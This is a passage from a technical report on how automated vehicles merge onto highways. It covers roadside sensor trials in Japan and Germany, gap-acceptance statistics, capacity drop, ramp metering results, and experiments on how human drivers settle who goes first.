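Another approach is to work with probabilities. *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (2021) uses a risk model to replace the phantom method's strict guarantee with a probabilistic one. The planner can then accept a merge when a hidden fast car is very unlikely. Somebody still has to choose the acceptable risk and know how often fast cars come from behind that barrier. The planner can also use data from sensors outside the vehicle. If a trustworthy sensor covers the hidden stretch and detects nothing there, the planner can delete the phantom.

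### Sensors beside the road

The most detailed published work on this at highway entrances comes from Japan. Between March 2020 and December 2021, the Japanese government tested a system at the Airport West entrance to Tokyo's Metropolitan Expressway, where the acceleration lane is only 66 m long. Mitsubishi Electric's *The Second Phase of Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) Automated Driving* (2022) describes the set-up. A roadside sensor measured the speed and length of each mainline car 148 m before the start of the acceleration lane. A computer calculated when the car would reach the start of the lane at constant speed, and a radio antenna just after the toll gate sent the predicted arrival time to test vehicles on the ramp.

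Traffic on that road was slow for a highway, mostly 50 to 75 km/h when uncongested. For cars at 50 km/h or more, 90.5 percent of predicted arrival times were within one second of the true time. For slower cars, only 20.3 percent were, because drivers in a queue constantly change speed. The engineers chose one second because the average headway was about three seconds, so a vehicle aiming for the middle of a gap could tolerate that much error. At 60 km/h, a car travels 17 m in one second. On a mainline with the reference headway of two seconds, the same error could put the merging car level with another vehicle.

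Rain had little effect on the errors. Moving the measuring point closer to the merge made them smaller, but it also gave the merging vehicle less time to use the information. The carmakers' association had asked for the sensor to be at least 177 m upstream, but that spot was on a bridge with no place for a foundation.

The ramp was the more serious limit. A test vehicle passed the toll gate at 20 km/h and then had to accelerate almost at once to reach 60 km/h before the merge. Mitsubishi Electric calculated that its earliest and latest possible arrival times were only 0.78 seconds apart. With cars about three seconds apart, the vehicle could shift its arrival by only about a quarter of the interval, even with accurate information about every car. For a target speed of 80 km/h it had no margin, because the antenna was too close to the lane for the vehicle to reach that speed.

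Later trials gave information earlier or continuously. *Release of effect verification of "Merging Support Information Provision System" by FOT* (2022), from Japan's road research institute NILIM, reports a test-track experiment in which sensors tracked the mainline cars over a whole section of road. A display showed merging human drivers the positions and speeds of those cars and the longest headway between them. On a 50 m acceleration lane, all 75 merges with the display succeeded, compared with 65 of 75 without it. Seven of the ten failures occurred in the 15 attempts with mainline cars at 90 km/h. On a 200 m lane, almost every merge succeeded with or without the display.

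That fits the geometry, since a driver has time to look on a long lane but not on a 50 m one. But the mainline traffic was five cars on a test track, and the human drivers could interpret the display in their own way. The test shows that the information is useful, but not that an automated planner would use it as well as they did.

Since March 2025, automated trucks have used a roadside sensing system on the Shin-Tomei Expressway between Tokyo and Nagoya. Roadside lidars measure mainline vehicles, and a transmitter on the ramp sends their positions, speeds and headways to the truck every 0.1 seconds. Nakagawa, Yamamoto and colleagues report in *自動運転トラック向け路車協調システムの開発* that the developers changed the method they had designed for cars. Because a heavy truck accelerates slowly, it adjusts its arrival time by slowing down on the ramp rather than speeding up.

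MLIT's report covers 74 merges with roadside data and 48 without. In 64 percent of the merges with data, the truck could merge without adjusting its timing. In 27 percent, or 20 merges, it delayed its acceleration to meet a gap, and in 9 percent traffic left it less than the desired safety distance. Without the data, a following mainline vehicle changed lanes to avoid the truck in 8.3 percent of merges. This never happened in the 20 merges with adjusted timing. Nakagawa and colleagues report a rate of 4 percent for merges with data.

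These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true rate had stayed at 8.3 percent, there would still be about an 18 percent chance of seeing no avoiding lane changes in 20 merges. The acceleration lanes were also about 500 m long, which is generous even for a truck. The ministry plans a harder test on the Tohoku Expressway, where the lane is about 200 m. Another trial was scheduled for September to November 2026 at the Yoyogi entrance in Tokyo, a short, curved urban merge.

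Hanshin Expressway, a road operator in Osaka, used roadside radars and a mobile network to support automated shuttle buses to the 2025 World Expo. Its *大阪駅・中之島駅ルート（阪神高速）の結果* (2026) reports an average of 0.12 seconds between detecting a vehicle and sending the data. In September 2025, a driver had to take over in one of 79 merges and one of 82 lane changes. These figures come from a junction where the bus changed lanes and an entrance where other vehicles merged in front of it, so they don't cover a bus entering from a ramp.

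German projects have concentrated on building a complete picture of the traffic. In Providentia, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) mounted cameras and radars on gantries and masts along the A9 autobahn, about 10 m up, where trucks block much less of the view. TUM's *Interview with Prof. Alois Knoll on the benefits of intelligent traffic systems* explains that software combines their data into a digital twin, a live model with the position and speed of every road user. TUM (2022) reports that the successor project's twin was running reliably around the clock and that the university considered it suitable for highways, but this is evidence only about the sensing, not about merges.

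MEC-View, a project in Ulm led by the car supplier Bosch, tested merges, but at a town junction. Advanced Manufacturing Madrid's *How cars and infrastructure work together in automated city driving*, which reprints Bosch's account, describes a side road with a poor view of the main road. Sensors on streetlights detected traffic on the main road, and an automated car used the data to pick a gap and join without stopping. Ulm University, a partner in the project, stresses how quickly the system combined data from different sensors. A car merging at town speeds needs to gain far less speed than one on a highway ramp.

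### How much delay matters

Radio delay looks like a minor problem in these trials. At Airport West, choosing a frequency and transferring the data took 475 milliseconds at first and 324 after improvements. On the A9, the Car2MEC project delivered messages from one car to another in under 30 milliseconds over a mobile network with computers close to the road, according to a press release carried by Stockhouse (2019). At 100 km/h, a car travels 9 m in 324 milliseconds. If the message includes the time of measurement, the receiver can correct for this movement, and the only remaining error comes from changes in speed. For a car braking at 3 m/s², that error is about 16 cm.

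The delay at Airport West mattered mainly because the test vehicles drove through a small area of radio coverage. Some left it before the transfer finished and received nothing. After the engineers shortened the exchange, every vehicle in the test runs got its message.

Predictions of what drivers will do over the next several seconds are much harder to improve. A continuous feed helps because the planner can correct its prediction as soon as a mainline driver brakes or speeds up, but the merging vehicle still needs enough ramp or lane left to react.

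### Vehicles that share what they detect

A connected vehicle on the mainline can also report the other vehicles its sensors detect. This shared perception only describes the traffic and doesn't involve negotiating who goes first. A mainline car with rearward sensors could alert a merging vehicle to a fast car hidden by the ramp's barrier, without new roadside equipment.

Such a car is in the right place only by chance. At 1,800 vehicles per hour and 100 km/h, a 200 m stretch of the nearest lane holds 3.6 vehicles on average. If one vehicle in ten shares its detections, the chance that at least one sharing vehicle is on that stretch is about 32 percent. If one in two does, the chance is about 92 percent. On a nearly empty road, there may be no other vehicle to report a car approaching at 200 km/h, which is when the merging vehicle needs to see farthest.

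If no shared-perception message mentions a vehicle behind the barrier, either the lane is empty or no participating sensor can see it. To rule out the phantom vehicle, the planner needs a message that gives both the area the sender can see and what it has detected there. A roadside sensor with a fixed, known field of view can provide this more easily than a passing car, whose view keeps changing.

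But a fixed sensor can also be wrong. In MLIT's report on trials with automated buses on ordinary roads, roadside sensors cut the share of right turns at traffic lights that needed manual intervention from 14.5 to 3.9 percent (in Japan, right turns cross oncoming traffic). In Shijonawate, near Osaka, however, a programming error caused a roadside lidar system to signal that a bus could cross a junction when it should have stopped for an oncoming vehicle. Staff on the bus had to take over several times, and the repair took about 19 days. In Shimotsuke, north of Tokyo, a camera's mounting sank by a few millimetres, which shifted its view enough to affect detection.

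A false "clear" is worse than no data, because a planner without data would still allow for a hidden vehicle. Sending a measure of confidence with each message, as the Osaka system does, is a partial remedy. Mitsubishi Electric proposed a similar warning for Airport West whenever mainline traffic drops below 50 km/h, because the arrival times are then unreliable. Neither would necessarily catch a programming error like the one in Shijonawate, where the system sent wrong data with no sign that it was unreliable. A merging vehicle can guard against such errors by checking the roadside data against its own sensors as its view opens, provided it does so while it can still stop.

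## How often does dense traffic leave a usable gap, and what if it does not?

Even a vehicle with a perfect view of the mainline can merge only if traffic leaves a large enough gap. At 1,800 vehicles per hour, headways average two seconds, but the chance of a usable gap depends more on how much they vary than on that average.

### Counting the long headways

Traffic engineers usually express the critical gap as a time, the shortest headway that a driver will merge into. At 100 km/h, a comfortable headway of four seconds puts two front bumpers 111 m apart. A five-metre car that merges into the middle has about 51 m, or 1.8 seconds, in front and the same behind.

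The simplest model of traffic assumes that vehicles arrive at random, each independently of the one before. If q vehicles pass per second, the share of headways longer than t seconds is then e^(−qt). At 1,800 vehicles per hour, q is 0.5:

| Headway longer than | Share of all headways | One comes along every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 37% | 5 s |
| 3 s | 22% | 9 s |
| 4 s | 13.5% | 15 s |
| 6 s | 5% | 40 s |
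| 9.3 s | 1% | 3.5 min |

Long gaps take up more of the road than short ones, so a vehicle that reaches the end of the ramp at a random moment is more likely to be beside a long one. The chance that the headway alongside exceeds t is (1 + qt)e^(−qt). For four seconds this is 41 percent, compared with 13.5 percent of all headways. The average headway alongside is four seconds, compared with two seconds for all headways.

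But the vehicle may also be in the wrong part of that gap, too close to the car ahead or behind. If the reference car accelerates and moves over without adjusting its position, it has at least one second clear both in front and behind in about 31 percent of cases.

The car also has few gaps to choose from. During its 9.3 seconds of acceleration, mainline traffic gains 64 m on it, and vehicles are 56 m apart on average, so only about one passes. There is about a 54 percent chance that at least one gap alongside the car during that time has a headway above four seconds. Accelerating at 2.5 m/s² instead of 1.5 would put the car 26 m farther forward in the traffic, or about half the average spacing. That can move it from the edge of a gap to the middle, but is seldom enough to reach a different gap.

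### How drivers decide that a gap is big enough

Calculations like these usually assume that all drivers have the same critical gap and apply it consistently. In *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, a chapter of a US monograph on traffic flow, Troutbeck and Brilon call this unrealistic but mostly harmless, because differences between drivers lower the number who can enter, inconsistency raises it, and the two effects nearly cancel. Observers can't measure a critical gap directly; they learn only that it lies between the largest gap a driver refused and the gap the driver took.

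The critical gap, the smallest a driver will accept, also shrinks as the vehicle nears the end of the acceleration lane. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) reviews work by Hwang and Park, who concluded that the remaining distance is the most important factor in whether a driver accepts a gap. In congested traffic, some drivers in the acceleration lane pass several mainline vehicles before they find a gap they like.

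In recorded merges, vehicles often accept margins of only a few seconds. *Extraction and Analysis of Highway On-Ramp Merging Scenarios from Naturalistic Trajectory Data* (2021) measures this margin as the time between one vehicle leaving a point on the road and the next vehicle reaching it. Among vehicles that merged in front of a mainline vehicle, half left less than 3.0 seconds and a quarter left less than 2.0. Among those that merged behind one, half left less than 4.0 seconds and a quarter left less than 2.6. A short time isn't always dangerous, because the distance often grows after the merge.

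Developers choose an automated vehicle's critical gap, and a cautious choice can rule out nearly every gap in dense traffic. Tang and Hu (2025), in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*, require a headway of τ + v/b + u/b, where τ is the following driver's response time, v the mainline speed, u the merging speed and b the maximum braking rate. In effect, this gives both the merging vehicle and the one behind it enough time to brake to a stop. With a response time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², the required headway is 10.3 seconds at 100 km/h. Only 0.6 percent of random headways at 1,800 vehicles per hour are that long, or one every five or six minutes. A rule that accounted for the stopping distance of the vehicle in front would allow far shorter headways, but it would have to assume how hard that vehicle can brake.

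### Stopping at the end of the lane

A car that stops at the end of the acceleration lane needs a much longer headway than one that merges at speed. While it accelerates at a rate a to the mainline speed v, a mainline car holding that speed gains v²/(2a) on it, or v/(2a) in time. For the reference car, that is 257 m or 9.3 seconds, excluding car lengths and any safety margin. With an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the time is 5.6 seconds.

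Under random arrivals, the average wait for a headway of at least T seconds is (e^(qT) − qT − 1)/q. Engineers call this Adams' delay, after a 1936 paper, and it applies to a vehicle with no queue ahead of it. If nobody on the mainline gave way, the reference car would wait 194 seconds (3.2 minutes), while a car that accelerates at 2.5 m/s² would wait about 25 seconds. If the reference car also requires a one-second margin when the car behind has caught up, its average wait rises to 5.4 minutes. The wait grows exponentially with T, so small changes in acceleration or caution change it greatly.

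The same formula gives the wait at the stop signs on the Arroyo Seco Parkway. A car that accelerates at 1.5 m/s² needs an 8.2-second gap to join traffic moving at the 89 km/h limit. The average wait for that gap is nine seconds when the nearest lane carries 600 vehicles per hour and almost two minutes when it carries 1,800.

These waits depend on the assumption of random arrivals, which is known to be poor in dense traffic. At the reference flow, the exponential formula predicts about 88 headways per hour shorter than a tenth of a second, which would require cars to overlap. Troutbeck and Brilon describe better models, in which some vehicles travel in platoons at a fixed short headway and the rest drive freely behind them with longer, random headways. Their formula for the average wait gives very different results for four traffic streams that all carry 1,800 vehicles per hour:

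| Traffic in the nearest lane | Headways over 4 s | Average wait at 1.5 m/s² | Average wait at 2.5 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully random | 13.5% | 3.2 min | 25 s |
| Every headway at least 1 s, the rest random | 5% | 2.1 h | 3.1 min |
| Half the vehicles in platoons 1 s apart | 11% | 4 min | 31 s |
| Five in six vehicles in platoons 1 s apart | 10% | 30 s | 12 s |

Platoons help the waiting car because they leave long empty stretches between them. Evenly spread traffic is the worst case because it has almost no headways of nine seconds. Highway traffic at this flow certainly has platoons, so a wait of hours is unlikely, but three minutes is only a rough figure. Automated vehicles that all kept the same steady headway would make the nearest lane harder to join from a standstill.

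The wait is also much worse for a queue than for one car. If every vehicle on a ramp has to accelerate from a standstill at 1.5 m/s², and a second one can follow three seconds later through the same long gap, the random-arrival model predicts that about 23 vehicles per hour can merge, or 144 if they accelerate at 2.5 m/s². A moderately busy ramp carries several hundred vehicles per hour.

### When somebody has to give way

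Suppose a car enters the mainline at 80 km/h, 20 m ahead of a car doing 100 km/h. If it keeps accelerating at 1.5 m/s² and the other driver does nothing, the gap shrinks by 10.3 m before the speeds match. That leaves 9.7 m, which the car behind covers in 0.35 seconds. The cars don't collide, but any braking ahead could cause a collision.

If the mainline driver eases off for the four seconds before the other car moves over, slowing at 1 m/s², roughly the effect of lifting off the accelerator, the driver drops back 8 m and slows to 86 km/h. The entering car then has a 28 m gap behind it, which shrinks by less than a metre before the two cars' speeds match, leaving it about 1.1 seconds ahead. The mainline driver loses another 8 m returning to 100 km/h at the same rate, so yielding delays that driver by about 0.6 seconds in total.

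The timing of the braking matters more than its strength. If the mainline driver reacts 1.5 seconds late, only after the car has moved over, and then brakes twice as hard, the distance still shrinks to about 12 m. For early braking to help, the mainline driver must recognise that someone is about to merge, and the merging driver must recognise that the other is making room.

A vehicle can merge without such help if the gap behind it never shrinks below the margin it requires. If it moves over at speed u with room d behind it, then accelerates at rate a while the mainline car behind holds a steady speed v, the gap at its smallest is d − (v − u)²/(2a). The car in the example would need 38 m behind it instead of 20 m to keep a one-second margin without help. The gap in front must also be large enough, but the merging vehicle can usually control that by itself.

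A merging vehicle needs cooperation to stay safe only when it cannot reach any gap that meets this condition and has also passed the last point at which it can stop in its lane. A mainline vehicle must then slow down or change lanes, or the merging vehicle must run onto the shoulder, if there is one. While the merging vehicle can still stop, it can avoid a collision without anyone's help.

Even a perfectly safe vehicle may be unable to merge unless other vehicles cooperate. If every headway in a lane is two seconds, a car that requires one second in front and one behind will never merge, however long its own lane, unless someone makes room. It needs a headway of about 2.4 seconds even at matched speed, and far more from a standstill. Where long enough headways do occur, cooperation only saves time, though the table of waits shows that the time saved may range from seconds to hours.

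A merging vehicle can stay safe without anyone else giving way by slowing down early or waiting, provided that it drives slowly enough to be able to stop. For the reference car in a 100 m lane, that means at most 68 km/h.

Slowing early is also much better than stopping at the end. Suppose the car rolls along the ramp at 50 km/h until a headway of at least four seconds arrives, then accelerates into it. Mainline traffic passes it half as fast as it would pass a parked car, so the average wait is about 18 seconds instead of nine. The car covers about 240 m of ramp in that time and needs a clear view of the mainline throughout. Many ramps are too short for this, or hide the mainline for most of their length.

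Waiting for a large gap also works better for one vehicle than for a steady stream of them. If all entering vehicles merge at speed but accept only headways of four seconds or more, with a second vehicle following three seconds later where there is room, the nearest lane can take about 310 of them per hour. A ramp carrying 600 vehicles per hour would overload it. Either entering drivers accept shorter headways, which leaves less room for the drivers behind them, or mainline drivers slow down or change lanes. Adding 600 vehicles per hour to a lane carrying 1,800 would reduce the average headway to 1.5 seconds if nobody changed lanes. Mainline drivers therefore make room on a busy ramp, and when one vehicle waits for a large gap, the vehicles behind it depend on those drivers instead.

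### How merges start congestion

A vehicle that merges below the mainline speed sets off a shockwave behind it and also leaves a void in front, because the traffic ahead pulls away while it speeds up. The void is lost capacity. A car that enters at 80 km/h falls back 10 m relative to the traffic ahead, which wastes 0.37 seconds of the highway lane's time. The reference car, which starts from a stop in a 100 m lane and enters at 62 km/h, wastes about 1.3 seconds. With 400 such entries per hour, the highway lane would lose about 4 percent of its time in the first case and 14 percent in the second. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, since another merging vehicle can move into a void.

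Tang and Hu describe a trade-off in when an automated vehicle merges. Merging early in the acceleration lane, at low speed, holds up more vehicles for longer and leaves a larger speed difference for the driver behind. Waiting until the vehicle is going faster disturbs traffic less but leaves less lane in which to find a gap.

Once a queue forms upstream of a merge, fewer vehicles per hour get through the merge than just before, an effect engineers call capacity drop. In its table of earlier studies, *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) lists drops of 2 to 5 percent at a ramp in Minneapolis, 5 to 18 percent in San Diego and 25 percent on the M6 in Britain. The range for one San Diego site starts slightly below zero, so some queues may have formed with almost no loss. The drop varies by site and by day, and the same merge can lose 5 percent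 on one occasion and 18 percent on another.

Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad (2005), in *On-Ramp Metering Experiments to Increase Freeway Merge Capacity*, recorded on video how congestion developed at an on-ramp to Interstate 805 in San Diego. A queue first formed in the lane nearest the ramp. When about 16 vehicles had accumulated on a stretch of roughly 240 m, many drivers began changing lanes to escape the slow traffic, which spread the queue across the whole highway. The flow out of the merge then fell, and without intervention it stayed low for the rest of the rush hour. The threshold of 16 vehicles recurred from day to day.

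| Merge | Flow before (vehicles per hour) | Flow after | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interstate 805, San Diego, October 2003 | 9,600 | 8,700 | 9% |
| Interstate 805, San Diego, August 2004 | 9,650 | 8,600 | 11% |
| State Route 22, Orange County, June 2004 | 6,760 | 5,760 | 15% |
| Hanshin Expressway, Osaka | 1,396 | 1,283 | 8% |

The California flows are for all lanes together. The Osaka figures come from *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks* (2025), which analyses a merge on the Higashi-Osaka Line. Congestion began there at a flow below the model's estimate of the road's capacity, possibly because merging vehicles act as slow-moving obstacles until they gain speed.

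Researchers disagree about how much of the drop comes from slow merging itself. *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022) reports a simulation in which vehicles entering from one ramp at a third of the mainline speed reduced the flow, mainly because of their low speed and the safe following distances. This did not require a queue. The drop disappeared when vehicles merged at full speed and the ramp signal let them into every gap that was long enough. This fits the arithmetic of voids and is a good reason for vehicles to merge fast.

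Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, attribute the capacity drop to drivers already on the mainline. They filmed two busy expressway sections in Nanjing with drones and tracked each vehicle. Some drivers who had slowed down were late to speed up again when the car ahead did. Two drivers in one group reacted about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds later than normal following would predict. At two seconds per vehicle, about two more vehicles could have passed during each delay. Sudden braking and aggressive lane changes often trigger these delays, so a merge that forces someone to brake can still cause them. Heavy trucks are late even without a trigger because they accelerate slowly.

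On this account, the size of the drop depends on where and when the delays happen. If a second driver hesitates downstream soon after the first, the wave of slowing from the second partly closes the void in front of the first, so the combined drop is smaller than the sum of the drops each delay would cause alone. Han and colleagues use this to explain why a moving traffic jam releases fewer vehicles than a queue standing in a fixed place.

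The reference flow is close to the level at which traffic breaks down at merges. Asgharzadeh and Kondyli (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Geometry and Control on Freeway Merge Bottleneck Capacity*, analysed 14 months of detector data from 17 merges in California, Kansas and Florida. They defined capacity as the flow at which traffic has a 15 percent chance of breaking down, and found it to be 2,048 passenger cars per hour per lane on three-lane highways without ramp signals, 1,959 on four-lane ones and 1,745 on five-lane ones. In their fitted curves, a flow of 1,800 cars per hour per lane gives a 1.4 percent chance of breakdown in any five minutes on a three-lane highway, 3.4 percent on a four-lane one and about 28 percent on a five-lane one. Over an hour at that flow, the chance would be roughly 15 percent on three lanes and a third on four.

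The length of the acceleration lane made no statistically significant difference to the flow before breakdown (p = 0.08) or the chance of breakdown (p = 0.10) in a comparison of four-lane sites with acceleration lanes shorter and longer than 274 m. With so few sites, a modest effect is still possible, and because the comparison was between long lanes and slightly shorter ones, it doesn't show what happens at 60 m. It does suggest that, at ordinary merges, the number of vehicles matters much more than the length of the acceleration lane.

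### What ramp meters do

A ramp meter releases only a few vehicles at a time, which breaks up the groups that arrive together from a nearby traffic light and keeps the flow into the merge low enough for the nearest highway lane to absorb. Modern meters use detectors in the road to adjust their rate about every 20 or 30 seconds.

Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad tested whether a ramp meter could undo a capacity drop. Their detectors measured occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is over the sensor. When occupancy rose to 27 percent, the meter cut the ramp flow to 400 vehicles per hour, about one every nine seconds. Once occupancy fell below 22 percent, the queue in the lane nearest the ramp had fewer than 16 vehicles, and the meter could let more in.

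The result depended heavily on the rate. At 900 vehicles per hour, the drop came back at once in all three trials. At 600 to 620, the merge kept carrying about 9,100 to 9,200 vehicles per hour, about 6 or 7 percent more than the 8,600 it carried when congested. This lasted 13.5 minutes on one day and at least 17 on another, when a crash or other incident downstream ended the trial. Rates of 700 to 740 gave mixed results, from no recovery to 13 minutes. The automated trials produced usable data on only two mornings, and at one site.

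Metered merges also had higher capacity in Asgharzadeh and Kondyli's data, at 2,248 cars per hour per lane with three lanes and 2,132 with four. Both figures are about 9 or 10 percent higher than without meters. Part of that difference could reflect where road authorities choose to put meters, since nobody assigned them to ramps at random.

The best evidence from a whole city comes from Minneapolis and St Paul, where drivers' complaints led the Minnesota legislature to order a shutdown of the ramp meters. The state switched off all of its roughly 430 meters for almost eight weeks in autumn 2000. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compared five weeks of data from before the shutdown with data collected during it. On the four corridors it studied, freeway traffic volume fell by 9 percent and peak throughput by 14 percent without the meters. Travel time rose by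 22 percent, or 2.5 minutes over about nine miles.

Drivers waited an average of 2.3 minutes at the meters, so a driver who met a meter and made a trip of that length saved almost no time overall. Across the region, the consultants valued the travel time saved at only about $247,000 a year out of total benefits of $40 million. Much more of the benefit came from more predictable trips. The average also doesn't show that metering shifts some of the benefit from people who enter near the centre and wait at a meter to people who enter farther out and don't.

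The most striking change was in crashes, which rose in peak periods from 261 on metered freeways and ramps before the shutdown to 476 during it. Crashes increase in autumn anyway as daylight shortens and the weather worsens, and the consultants estimated from earlier years that this alone would have produced 377. The actual count was 26 percent higher than that estimate. Sideswipes tripled and rear-end crashes rose by 15 percent, as expected if vehicles enter in groups and force their way into a crowded lane. The 26 percent figure depends heavily on the seasonal correction, and one autumn with bad weather could distort it.

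Minnesota then switched the meters back on, but ran fewer of them and capped the wait at four minutes. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary, freeway travel times were 5 to 10 percent longer in 2001 than in 2000. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the reduced metering and how much from growth in traffic. In March 2002, the state began moving to meters that respond to both freeway conditions and the length of the ramp queue.

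Simulations predict larger gains from coordinating neighbouring ramp meters, which spreads the delay across several ramps. In *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026), a simulation of Amsterdam's A10 ring road from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., coordinated metering cut total delay by 59 percent compared with no control. The field results are a better guide to what a city would get, because the simulated drivers all follow the same rules and none divert to other roads in protest.

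A ramp meter also makes the individual merge harder. Zhao, Wu and colleagues point out in *Optimal Control-Based Eco-Ramp Merging System for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that vehicles that have to stop have less distance left to reach the mainline speed. An automated vehicle probably still benefits from the meter, because it enters alone, at a predictable moment, into traffic that the meter has kept below the point of breakdown. But the meter controls only how many vehicles enter and does not open a gap for any one of them.

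Traffic in the nearest mainline lane seems to matter as much as traffic on the ramp. One afternoon on State Route 22, capacity dropped when 1,200 vehicles per hour were entering from the ramp and 1,350 were arriving in the nearest lane. Eleven minutes later, the merge was back at its original flow even though the ramp flow had risen to 1,600, because only 1,000 were arriving in the nearest lane. Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad suggested upstream signs advising drivers in that lane to slow slightly, so that some would change lanes and leave room for entering vehicles. They didn't test the idea, and one afternoon's observation is thin evidence for it.

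## How do human drivers settle who goes first?

Some mainline drivers make room for entering vehicles even when no sign advises it. They can move over a lane (a courtesy lane change) or slow down to widen the gap ahead of them. If they do neither and the entering driver moves in anyway, the driver behind has to brake. Traffic engineers call this a forced merge. In each case the drivers have a few seconds to settle who goes first, mostly by watching how the other vehicle moves.

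### How often mainline drivers make room

Van Beinum, Farah and colleagues (2018), in *Driving behaviour at motorway ramps and weaving segments*, looked for both favours in helicopter video of 14 Dutch motorway sites, three of them on-ramps. They filmed each site for half an hour on a summer afternoon in free-flowing traffic. At the on-ramps, courtesy lane changes made up 4, 6 and 9 percent of all lane changes, or roughly one for every six to ten merges. The busiest ramp had the highest share. The earliest of these drivers changed lanes 100 m before the ramp met the motorway, a distance that takes 3.6 seconds to cover at 100 km/h.

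Slowing was harder to detect. Van Beinum and colleagues compared the headways and speeds of 165 mainline drivers at the moment a vehicle merged in front of them with those ten seconds earlier, and found no significant difference. The driver in the previous section's example, who eased off for four seconds, dropped back only 8 m, or about 0.3 seconds, which could easily be missed among headways that vary by two or three seconds. But that driver also slowed by 14 km/h, and the average speeds in the Dutch data differed between the two moments by only 1 km/h at the busier sites and 3 km/h at the quieter ones. A few of the 165 drivers may have slowed by 14 km/h, but most of them can't have.

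Van Beinum and colleagues review British work by Kusuma and colleagues, which found that 91 percent of traffic slowed at the start of a weaving section, where an acceleration lane continues as an exit lane. Some of those drivers were probably slowing to leave. In a queue, drivers from the ramp and the mainline take turns. The ratio differs between sites but stays about the same however slowly the queue moves. An automated vehicle that waits in a queue until it has legal priority, or pushes in out of turn, breaks a custom that other drivers expect it to follow.

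### Where people merge and which gaps they take

The Dutch on-ramps had acceleration lanes of 300 to 340 m, and about two thirds of entering drivers merged in the first quarter, within roughly 80 m. At the busiest ramp, they were on average 1.2 seconds behind their new leader when they moved over, and 1.4 seconds behind ten seconds later. Researchers call this gradual widening "relaxation." At the two quieter ramps the change was too small to distinguish from chance. An automated vehicle that requires a two-second gap from the moment it merges therefore needs more room than many of the drivers around it, who accept a short gap and widen it somewhat afterwards.

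Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map*, analysed four entrances from exiD, a set of recordings of 69,172 vehicles at seven German highway entrances and exits. The four entrances had acceleration lanes of about 160 to 220 m. Cars merged all along the lane, while trucks and vans mostly used the middle and the end. Drivers merged after a little over a third of the lane when no mainline vehicle was within 100 m behind them, and after about half when one was. At two of the sites, 96 of 1,392 and 82 of 1,655 merging vehicles were cars that crossed the solid line before the point where merging is allowed.

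In fewer than 6 percent of these merges, a mainline vehicle that had been behind the entering vehicle passed it before the merge. Those merges took longer and used more of the acceleration lane. Li and colleagues left out cases in which the entering vehicle passed a mainline vehicle ahead of it, because they were so rare. So in light traffic, the order almost always stays as it was when the entering vehicle reached the acceleration lane. The percentages may not apply to other ramps, because the four sites differed so much that Li and colleagues advise against pooling their data.

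The critical gap only loosely describes what drivers do. In *Merging behaviour*, Marczak, Daamen and Buisson (2013) compared accepted and rejected gaps at a Dutch and a French motorway site and found that drivers often rejected a larger gap than the one they finally accepted. At both sites, acceptance was predicted by the size of the gap and the speed difference between the merging vehicle and the one that would end up behind it. The distance left to the end of the lane mattered at only one site, which is hard to reconcile with Hwang and Park's conclusion that it is the most important factor.

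*Now or never* (Zgonnikov, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects merging decisions. Its 24 participants, nearly all in their twenties, watched videos from the driver's seat of a car in an acceleration lane, with another car approaching in the side mirror. Each participant made 360 decisions, pressing one key to merge in front of the other car and another to refuse. They accepted more gaps when the lane would end in four seconds than when it would end in six. But the participant's car was travelling at 119 km/h in the four-second videos and 79 km/h in the six-second ones, so its speed may explain part of the difference.

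The participants accepted gaps of 20 m about half the time and gaps of 40 m most of the time, similar to what Marczak and colleagues recorded on real roads. In the 20 m videos, the other car was closing at 12 or 18 km/h. A car that moved over there and accelerated at 1.5 m/s² would be less than half a second ahead if the driver behind did not react. People who accept such gaps are counting on accelerating harder or on the other driver's help.

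Refusing a gap took about 0.7 seconds longer than accepting one, and a car at 100 km/h covers 19 m of acceleration lane in that time. When time was short, participants who spent more of it looking at the mirror accepted fewer gaps. In the videos with the least time on both counts, among decisions that took about 1.4 seconds, participants accepted about 70 percent of gaps if they had spent less than 57 percent of the time on the mirror, and about 25 percent if they had spent more than 75 percent. People who already have doubts may look longer, so this doesn't prove that looking at the mirror makes drivers more cautious.

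### Two drivers, no right of way

Recordings from the road can't easily show whether a driver who goes first is pushy or just better placed. In a study of congested merges, Wang and colleagues labelled mainline drivers "rude" if they passed the entering car and "courteous" if they slowed for it. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, object that identical drivers could produce the same pattern if their vehicles started at different positions and speeds. To separate the effect of the driver from that of the starting conditions, they designed an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which they controlled those positions and speeds.

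In one experiment, nine pairs of people sat in the same room, hidden from each other and wearing noise-cancelling headphones. Each person used an accelerator and a brake pedal to control one of two simulated vehicles, and saw both from above on a screen. The vehicles approached a point where two lanes became one, at about 10 m/s (36 km/h). They first drove through a 50 m tunnel, where the participants could judge the speeds but not change them. The participants then had 50 m, or about five seconds, to settle who went first. The researchers asked them to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and told them that neither vehicle had the right of way. After a collision, they had to wait 20 seconds, which was longer than a trial.

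The researchers varied the projected headway and the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The projected headway is the distance between the two front bumpers when the first vehicle reaches the merge point, if both hold their speed. It ranged from zero to 4 m, with either driver ahead. This was always less than the 4.5 m length of a vehicle, so every trial began on a collision course. The speeds were either equal or 0.8 m/s apart. Each pair drove each of the 11 combinations ten times, for 990 trials in all.

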